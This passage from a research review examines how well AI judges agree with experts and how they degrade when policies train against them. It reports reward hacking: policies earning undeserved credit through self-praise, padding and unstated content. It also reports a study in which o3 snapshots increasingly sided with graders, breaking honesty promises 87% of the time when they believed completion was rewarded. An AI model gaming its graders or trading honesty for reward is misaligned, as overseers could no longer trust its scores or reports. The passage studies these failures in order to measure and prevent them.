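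Comparing progress on diligence memos, novels and running a company would help to tell the views apart. A model can write memos and novels any number of times, but only memos can have a decent grader. Profits are a clear measure of success in running a company, but the model gets one attempt and the result takes years. If the transfer view is right, all three should improve together as verifiable training grows. If graders are what matters, memos should improve well before novels. If the practice view is right, running a company should improve last, however good the graders get.

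## Do model judges agree with experts, and does agreement rise with each generation?

For the range of trainable tasks to keep widening, model judges must come close to agreeing with experts and get closer with each generation. On the stall view, judges come close only where the work has checkable answers. Researchers can test this without training a policy, by having judges grade finished work that experts have also graded. The results are roughly a best case for how well a judge would grade during training, because no policy has been learning to exploit its mistakes.

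### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose experts mark 100 rubric criteria across a batch of diligence memos and find that the memos meet 90 of them. A judge that marks every criterion as met agrees with the experts 90% of the time without reading a memo. Another judge catches 8 of the 10 failures but wrongly rejects 8 of the 90 criteria that the memos met. It also agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but it is far more useful because training depends on detecting failures.

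*Cohen's kappa* tells the two apart by correcting for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both graders marked at random but kept their own rates of "met" and "unmet". Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For the judge that always marks "met", pₑ is 0.90, so κ is 0. The more careful judge marks "met" 84 times and "unmet" 16 times, so pₑ is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.772, and κ is 0.56.

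Several studies instead report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. A verdict's F1 is twice the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the number of times one grader gave it plus the number of times the other did. The careful judge gets 2 × 8 / (16 + 10) = 0.62 for "unmet" and 0.94 for "met".

| | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that always says "met" | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
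| Judge that catches 8 of 10 failures | 90% | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Even the better judge is wrong half the time when it says "unmet".

Model judges sometimes match human scores less often than a fixed guess does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human labels from seven public benchmarks. On HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies that people rated on several scales, three current language models gave exactly the human score between 39% and 55% of the time. A fixed guess that ignored the replies was right 60% of the time. Exact match is a demanding standard, since a judge that is always one level too low gets no credit, but the comparison shows why an agreement figure needs a baseline.

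### How far experts agree with each other

Even an ideal judge can't always agree with experts who disagree among themselves. On part of GDPval, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The highest agreement a judge could reach with them depends on why they disagreed.

The disagreements might all be slips. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and each expert finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

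p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p ≈ 0.82, so a judge that was always right would agree with a single expert 82% of the time. It would agree with the majority of three experts about 92% of the time, because a majority is wrong less often.

The disagreements might instead all be matters of taste. Experts could be unanimous on 42% of the comparisons and evenly split on the other 58%, which also gives 71% agreement. No judge could then agree with a single expert more than 71% of the time. Asking more experts wouldn't raise that limit, because the majority on a split question would be random.

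If we ignore ties, the ceiling for a judge is therefore between 71% and 82%, and we can't tell where from the agreement figure alone. Mistakes about a company's net debt are mostly slips, so labels from several experts would raise the ceiling for much of a diligence memo, but they might barely raise it for novels.

Researchers can also set the ceiling too low by accident. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models scored each answer. On whether the answer did what the question asked, the model judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.418 with those of individual raters, while the raters' scores had a correlation of 0.474 with each other. The same judges reached 0.519 against the average of all three raters, but this doesn't show that they did better than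 people, because averaging removes some of the raters' noise and so gave the judges an easier target.

A judge can also agree with human labels more often than human raters agree with each other, without understanding the work. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on long answers to questions from a Reddit forum, individual raters matched the rounded average of the others 55% of the time, while the three language models matched the human label 65–72% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human label 68% of the time, and no judge did significantly better.

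### How close current judges come

In medicine and science, the most detailed comparison comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who tested candidate judges before using any of them in training. The candidates marked a small model's answers to 2,000 questions, and the team compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On medical criteria, agreement ranged from 62% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to 93% for GPT-5. The Qwen model gave credit that the panel refused on 37% of the criteria, and did the reverse on only 1%.

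Mahmoud and colleagues then checked the panel against people. Medical and science experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each field, and the panel members reached a macro-F1 of between 79 and 81 out of 100. They describe this as within the range that other researchers have reported for agreement between human experts, including on HealthBench. Those reports cover different questions and answers, so they suggest, but don't establish, that the panel agrees with these experts about as closely as another expert would.

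Newer judges have done worse on HealthBench's own physician labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared the majority vote of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with the physicians' majority on whether responses met a criterion, using 1,000 items. Macro-F1 was 0.68 with the original criteria and 0.62 with HealthBench's official grading instructions. Han and Kim note that the physicians' agreement with each other was limited, which restricts how well any judge can score. They ran the judges at low reasoning settings, and three of the five were small models. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, also on HealthBench, the three language models agreed with the physicians' majority on 70–80% of the criteria.

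*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of open-ended questions in Chinese law, with 12,337 criteria that legal experts wrote. Three experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave the same verdict as an expert on 79% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so the 79% isn't high just because nearly every answer met most of the criteria. The judge also ranked pairs of models in the same order as the experts 90% of the time.

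The highest agreement figure comes from computer security. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to investigate copies of ten hacked servers, report what the attackers had done and plan the repairs. Three leading models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints, awarding up to three points for finding a problem and up to two for the plan to fix it. A security expert who hadn't seen those grades marked ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints. The expert and the judges reached a weighted kappa of 0.94. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point disagreement on a four-level scale counts only a ninth as much as the largest possible one. Because only one expert marked the work, the study also can't show how closely two experts would agree.

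Even so, 0.94 is far above the other figures, probably in large part because of how the team built the task. The researchers had carried out the attacks themselves, so they knew what was on each server, and each checkpoint named the evidence an agent should find. A judge with that list mostly has to recognise facts. Much of a diligence memo could be graded the same way if someone listed the contracts and debts that matter. Grading the memo's judgment about which risk deserves the most weight would still be more like applying the legal criteria, or harder.

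### Does a newer judge agree more?

Supporting the view that the range will keep widening requires a series in which the task, the answers and the experts' labels stay fixed and only the judge's generation changes. Mahmoud and colleagues' tests are a partial substitute, because they used the same experts' labels for judges released between 2024 and early 2026. The table shows their results alongside each judge's agreement with the panel. For panel members, this is agreement with the other two members.

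| Judge | Medicine: agreement with panel | Medicine: macro-F1 against experts | Science: agreement with panel | Science: macro-F1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 76.3 | 75.8% | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 80.2 | 92.1% | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 79.7 | 95.8% | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 80.6 | 96.2% | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 80.9 | 96.9% | 81.3 |

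Agreement with experts rose by four to six points from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025. From there to the newest models it changed by about a point at most, and for GPT-5.4 it fell slightly. The panel figures use a different measure and different answers, so they aren't on the same scale as the expert figures, but the expert columns alone show the levelling-off.

Agreement may have levelled off because the newest judges have reached the limit set by the experts' own inconsistency, in which case the test can no longer detect improvement. Or the judges may have stopped getting better at this kind of grading before reaching that limit. Labels from several experts on each criterion would help to separate these explanations, because they would leave room for a better judge to score higher. The initial rise is also hard to interpret, since GPT-4o-mini is a small model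 and GPT-OSS-120B is a large one, and some of the gain may come from size.

Cheap judges have probably improved more than the best ones. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, agreed with the panel on 89% of medical criteria and 85% of science criteria, about seven and nine points more than GPT-4o-mini. This matters for training because grading is a large part of the cost. But the panel included GPT-5.4, so OpenAI models may have agreed with the panel partly because they grade in similar ways to GPT-5.4.

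Anyone with an existing set of expert labels could test each new generation of judges against it for little money. Chen and colleagues paid their three experts about $221 in total to mark the 50 legal questions. Han and Kim collected nearly 130,000 model gradings for $237. Reusing the expert labels would limit the added cost to the model gradings.

### Judges that agree with each other

The table also shows that the newest judges agree with one another much more than we would expect from their agreement with experts. Developers often treat agreement among judges as a sign that the scores are right, and average several judges' scores to cancel out errors, but both practices depend on the judges making different mistakes.

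Suppose a judge's score for a memo is the memo's true quality plus an error. Quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 2. In one panel, the judges' errors are independent. In the other, half of the error variance is common to all the judges, perhaps because they all favour confident prose.

| | Two judges' scores with each other | One judge with true quality | Average of three judges with true quality | Average of very many judges with true quality |
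|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Half the error shared | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The judges in the two panels are equally accurate individually, but the panel whose members agree more is less accurate as a whole, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges.

Mukherjee and colleagues found signs of shared errors in their study of Indian languages. The figures are average correlations between individuals, so that the judges and the raters are compared on the same basis.

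| What they scored | Judge with judge | Rater with rater | Judge with rater | Judge–rater figure as a share of rater–rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Quality of the language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two more subjective questions, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The researchers counted only the first question as having a verifiable answer, and there the judges closed most of the gap. This matches what the stall view predicts. Only five models judged this benchmark, and one was GPT-4, which is now old. The setting may also exaggerate the problem, since judges could be weaker in Odia or Marathi than in English.

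Training the judges on human labels did little to fix this. Mukherjee et al. trained three open models to imitate people's scores on a separate set of community health questions. The judges began to use the full range of scores, but their correlation with people's scores rose only from about 0.08 to 0.13. He et al. got far better results when they trained a judge on experts' verdicts about instruction following, where the criteria were more explicit.

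Rewriting the rubric doesn't reliably help either. Han and Kim had five judges apply rubrics, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to clarify the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and, as a control, to rewrite an equal number of other clauses. They set out their hypotheses in advance. On a set of news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for any number of graders, while the control edits didn't raise it. The judges' agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, didn't detectably change (0.501 before, 0.494 after). On HealthBench and a set of chat replies, the edits didn't clearly improve either kind of agreement.

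Han and Kim's explanation is that a model editing an unclear clause has to choose a reading without knowing which one the experts had in mind. Suppose a memo's rubric says "addresses the lapsing supply contract". One expert might want the memo to mention the contract, and another might want a recommendation about it. The model could rewrite the clause to specify one of these, and the judges would then all agree, possibly on the wrong reading. A few expert labels would show which reading the experts meant.

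Judges from different companies can also make the same obvious mistake. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. When Han and Kim gave the judges a made-up reply that only asked for more information, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a differently built judge would make different mistakes. They compared language models that reason before answering with two *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They took the 84 wrong verdicts in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident and checked how three language models answered the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from how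 often they usually make that error on similar items. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated the errors almost as often, at 95% for Jev and 80% for the Decider. Voting among the judges never did reliably better than the most accurate judge alone.

Some of these errors may be reasonable answers that happened not to match the label. On the benchmarks with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked the raters' unwritten conventions. On English learners' essays, 36% of people's marks were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for any of the five judges in Jev's comparison, possibly because the judges took the rubric's wording too literally. The Decider largely avoided this problem. In one of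 its modes it matched the human marks 51.0% of the time, almost the same as the raters' 51.4%, which suggests at least some shared errors can be fixed. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't explain why it did so well.

### Grading work that the judge could not produce

Most of these figures come from judges grading work they could have improved on. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, and a panel of much newer models graded them. To train a leading model, a developer would need a judge that is accurate on work at or above the judge's own level. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that missed far more of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's, which is a reason to expect lower accuracy on such work.

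Chen and colleagues' legal judge comes closer to this test. The 27-billion-parameter model graded answers from much larger models, including the flagship of its own family, and still agreed with experts on 79% of criteria. But that figure is an average across all six models it graded, one of which had only 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether agreement fell on the best answers.

SecRespond suggests that a judge with enough help can grade work it is bad at doing. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of 23 models at planning repairs and second to last at finding problems, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall average. Both models and a third judge graded using the same checkpoints, and any two of the three gave the same score on 72–75% of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the judges differed mainly in strictness, which barely affected the ranking of the agents. This is good evidence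 that judging is easier than doing, as the case for widening assumes, provided an expert has already written down what to look for.

The same help limits what the judge can reward, because an agent that found a trace of the attack that wasn't in the checkpoints would earn no points for it. The researchers who planned these attacks were unlikely to miss much, but an analyst listing the risks in a real company's files could easily miss one. A judge relying on that list would have no way to tell that a memo identifying the missed risk was better than the list.

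## Does a judge stay accurate once a model is trained against it?

The agreement figures so far are a best case, because training a model against a judge makes it produce more of the attempts that the judge overrates. A judge that was right about most criteria at the start may be right about far fewer after a few hundred steps. Several teams have measured this by using a stronger judge, not used in training, to score the policy at regular intervals.

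### How many new credits are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, two on about 12,500 medical questions and two on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, they trained one copy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other against a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The panel of three leading models that had tested the judges then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the training score and the panel's score comes from the judge, not the rubric.

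Their main measure is the *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers 300 test questions and the training judge marks the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues pick out the criteria that the judge credits now but didn't credit 25 steps earlier, and check how many of these new credits all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

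Suppose the judge used to credit a diligence memo only for its net debt figure. Now it also credits the memo for flagging the supply contract (weight 3) and for comparing the price with similar sales (weight 2). If all three panel members find no such comparison in the memo, the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%.

The rate is the undeserved share of newly gained credits, so it can rise without the judge making more mistakes. If the policy gains 61 deserved and 39 undeserved credits early in training, the rate is 39%. If it later gains 20 deserved and 37 undeserved credits, the rate is 65%, mainly because it gains far fewer deserved credits.

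We can estimate how much of each judge's credit was undeserved before training using the error rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured on the untrained model's answers. This assumes that those answers met about 30% of the criteria, as the study's medical figures suggest.

| Judge and field | Undeserved share of credits before training (estimate) | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
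| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 31% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 44% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 15% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The estimates are rough, partly because they count a credit as undeserved when most of the panel rejects it, while the exploitation rate requires all three members to reject it. But the strong judge's accuracy seems to have held about steady or fallen slightly, while the weak judge did worse from the first check and then declined further.

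HealthBench provides a check independent of the training rubrics and the panel. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations every 50 steps. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained against the strong judge peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. These figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so the policy trained against the strong judge had a peak gain more than 40% larger and kept nearly all of it.

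### What the judges let through

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs and sorted them into three kinds of failure:

- Partial match (36%): the criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. A memo names the supply contract but not the date on which it lapses, and gets credit for both.
- Unstated content (35%): the judge treats something as present when the answer only hints at it. A memo lists the contract and mentions the change of owner, and the judge fills in the warning that connects them.
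- Loose match (29%): the judge accepts a related idea, or checks only the topic. A memo gives gross debt where the criterion asks for net debt.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of failures was nearly the same for both and barely changed over training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the failures reflect basic limits of checking work against a rubric. But the similarity might be specific to OpenAI's models, since OpenAI built both training judges and the models that described and sorted the failures.

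*MetaRubric* tests whether judges give credit for content that an answer doesn't state. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion, deleting everything that met it and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model, 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 deleted only the general remarks, the two judges gave the credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. The newer judge gave less undeserved credit, but a policy could still drop the substance and keep most of the reward.

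### A warning that needs no outside judge

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token:

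gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes such answers more likely. If a policy needs the rubric to flag the supply contract, a memo that flags it will be unlikely without the rubric, and the gap will be large. As the policy learns to flag the contract without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

In the weak-judge runs, the gap narrowed until the middle of training, then stopped narrowing or widened again. In the strong-judge runs, it kept narrowing until the end. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap always reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's own score did not show when the panel's score peaked, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

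This works because a model that sees the rubric already writes answers that score well on it. In medicine, the panel scored such answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, far above anything the policy achieved without the rubric. A policy that drifts from those answers while its training score rises is probably learning something other than the rubric. The measure can't detect a fault the rubric doesn't cover, though, because the comparison answers may have the same fault.

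Stopping at the right moment helped only slightly, as measured by the panel. Across policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against the weak medical judge, stopping where the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping where the training score was highest gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. The panel's score mostly levelled off in those runs, so the extra training was more wasteful than harmful.

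### When the reference score falls

Yang and colleagues found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them every 20 steps on questions from other sets. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, both graded the answers.

In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores from Claude and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Many of the late answers consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every one ran to the length limit.

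Yang and colleagues argue that a difference in taste between the two judges can't explain this, because a judge that always scores too high by the same amount would shift one curve without making the other bend down. They acknowledge that the argument fails if Claude's errors changed as the policy changed.

Their remedy, *rubric dropout*, leaves out random criteria at each training step and is meant to make shortcuts unreliable. All attempts at one prompt face the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose memo A is 6 points ahead of its group's average because of one criterion, and memo B is 6 points ahead because of three criteria worth 2 points each. If each criterion has a half chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points. But A's lead is always either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while B's has a standard deviation of only 1.7. Training therefore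 gets a steadier signal from a broadly better memo. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. A drawback is that a memo ahead only because it alone got the net debt right would have a lead as unsteady as A's.

The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
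|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout improved scores by up to 7 points late in training but raised the peak by no more than about 2, and science scores still fell more than 16 points from their peak by the end of training. The advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended training from about 1.3 passes through the data to two. At step 600 in medicine, GPT-4o-mini accepted 88% of the criteria and Claude 49% with the full rubric. With half the rubric dropped, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87% and Claude 52%, so most of the false credit remained. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none.

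Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each with probability one half removes the requirement only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which raised the late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

A stronger judge makes fewer errors, while dropout makes a judge's errors harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues used the weak judge in all their runs, so their results don't show whether dropout also helps when the judge is good.

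### Planting the errors on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all of a judge's biases, so it is hard to say why the policy exploits one and not another. Wang and colleagues built known biases into the judging. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added a 0.5 bonus if the answer had a chosen feature. They recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

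They tested four features (certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format) on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in two kinds of task. For each, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. The table shows the six runs in which the policy exploited the bonus.

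| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Test score, biased judge | Test score, unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
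| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner when that feature was more common in good answers. Training towards better answers spreads such a feature anyway, and the bonus then reinforces it. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so early training discouraged it. The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, but doing so caused the most damage, leaving the policy below its starting scores of 42.8 on the health test and 31.7 on the instructions test. The policy exploited the features in the same order when Wang and colleagues made the bonus smaller or larger.

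By this account, the most urgent biases in a judge of diligence memos would be those that resemble good practice, such as rewarding long lists of risks. But the step counts don't apply in other settings. In He and colleagues' work on instruction following, the policy began adding self-praise to its outputs early in training, even though nobody had deliberately biased the judge.

Once exploitation began, the policy's ability to produce the feature limited how fast it spread. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because the untrained model could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked. More capable policies would have less trouble with such formats, so this limit is likely to weaken as models improve.

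Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of exploitation in the training records, without access to the separate scores. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined responses from one training step at a time missed half of the cases, since stylistic drift shows up only when early and late answers are compared.

### Policies that reason about the grader

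The policies in these experiments could have found every shortcut by chance, but a model that knows it is being graded might work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards determine what it does.

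This is difficult to observe, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to help the user do the same thing whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

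R(grader wants it, others don't) − R(grader doesn't want it, others do)

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The published trends use a log-odds version of this difference, because a style the model already uses nearly always can't become much more common. Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party.

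They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, while their preferences between other parties changed little. In another test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

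| Snapshot | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the o3 snapshots reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to cheat on tests also increased the effect, raising the model's average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

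All of this concerns coding, where programs do most of the grading, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. It is still relevant to model judges. A policy that finds shortcuts by chance may never find a rare one, as happened with two of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted. A policy that reasons about its judge might look for shortcuts, so a capable model would be more likely to exploit a judge's rare errors than small-model experiments suggest. This reasoning would also make a capable model respond quickly to a better judge, but only on what it believes the judge checks.

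### Changing the rubric during training

Besides stronger judges, people who expect the range of trainable tasks to keep widening propose updating the rubric as the policy changes. One reason is that a fixed rubric stops distinguishing better answers from worse ones. Late in one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers to 41.2% of the prompts received full credit, so their scores no longer showed which was best. A search for phrases claiming that the answer met the requirements flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, including some that left out the derivation the question had asked for.

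*RARE* (2026) measured the benefit of revising a rubric by continuing to train one partly trained policy for 20 steps with the old rubric and, separately, with a revised one. The revised rubric was ahead by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. Both runs started from the same policy and saw the data in the same order, so the rubric explains the difference, but 20 steps are too few to show whether the advantage would last.

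*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further, with a model that writes a new rubric for each group of attempts after reading them. Part of that model's own reward for a criterion is

v(1 − v)

where v is the share of attempts that meet it. A criterion that four of eight memos meet earns 0.25, one that a single memo meets earns 0.11, and one that every memo meets earns nothing. This rewards criteria that tell the attempts apart, but not necessarily in the right direction. "Has fewer than ten pages" might split the memos evenly without saying anything about quality, and reversing every yes and no would leave the reward unchanged. The rubric writer therefore earns a further reward when its criteria put a separate set of answers in an order already known to be right.

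The researchers report that an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer trained in this way gave better results than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, now uses a model trained with the method for all AI answers in its search. In live tests, people searched more, stayed longer and showed more signs of approval than with the previous model. This evidence is unusually realistic, but time spent searching doesn't measure what an expert would think of the answers, and the tests compared two whole models rather than two ways of grading.

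Yang and colleagues kept a fixed rubric but gave more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed. The medical score late in training was 27.0, compared with 28.2 when the weights were left unchanged. They suspect the policy was learning to exploit those criteria. They used a simplified version of the reweighting method, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a criterion that separates attempts can reward tricks as well as real improvements.

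Another approach adds penalties as exploits appear. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes DR Tulu, a system trained to write research reports, whose developers kept generating negative rules for the exploits they detected during training. A developer using this approach on memos might notice that the policy had started to invent comparable sales and add a criterion against it. This works only for exploits that someone notices. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that rubrics updated during training can respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown. Its method instead imitates a cheating policy before training, so that developers can repair the rubric first.

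None of these methods helps if the judge misreads the new criteria. In DynamicRubric, for instance, the model that applies the rubrics stays fixed. More specific wording can help somewhat. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0% over training, which should leave less room for interpretation. The researchers note that this describes the rubrics' form and doesn't measure whether they separate good answers from bad.

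*MetaRubric* changes both the rubric and how answers are scored against it. For each criterion, its judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether that content has support. Only the lowest of the three scores counts, so a vague remark about the market can't get credit for a missing comparison. *MetaRubric* adopts new rubric wording only if it brings the judge closer to reference verdicts on cases kept out of training. Compared with training against an ordinary judge, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points, and scores on the hard version of HealthBench by about 2.5 to 3.2 points.

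### Does a strong judge prevent the stall or postpone it?

The strong-judge runs by Mahmoud and colleagues are the best evidence here for continued widening. The judge, an open model from 2025, graded nearly as well at the end of training as at the start. This contradicts the simplest version of the stall view, in which any judge loses accuracy once a policy trains against it. But the policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge had about 120 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate climbed by about 25 points each time, so the stronger policies didn't exploit the judge more. They didn't repeat the strong-judge run with larger policies, and none of their policies came close to the strong judge in ability.

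It is also unclear why the policy trained against the strong judge on HealthBench stopped improving after step 350. It may have learned all it could from the rubrics, or it may have been near its peak and about to get worse, as Gao and colleagues' formula predicts for any imperfect grader. Finding out which would take a run several times as long.

*MetaRubric* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench prompts with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell, much as with GPT-4o-mini. So a judge can be newer than GPT-OSS-120B and still fail, and the kind of error it makes may matter more than its generation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel on 91.0% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. But GPT-5-mini gave undeserved credit on 7.7% of criteria and withheld deserved credit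 on 1.4%, compared with 4.8% and 3.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. A policy gains more from a generous judge than from a harsh one, so a developer choosing a judge should check how often it gives undeserved credit, separately from its overall agreement.

The reference scores have weaknesses too. The panel only partly agreed with experts' verdicts, in a test that used answers from older models. A credit counts as wrong only if all three members reject it, so one lenient member can hide an error. One member, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as both training judges, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a smaller loss when the judge came from the same family as the training reward than when it was more distant. The true exploitation rates could therefore be higher, including for the strong judge. Nearly all of these experiments used a single run per setting, so some of the differences between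 runs may be chance.

Even an accurate judge can apply a poor rubric. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained against the strong judge, and no expert compared the two. The strong-judge result therefore removes only one obstacle to training models to give medical advice, in a case where the policy was much weaker than its judge.

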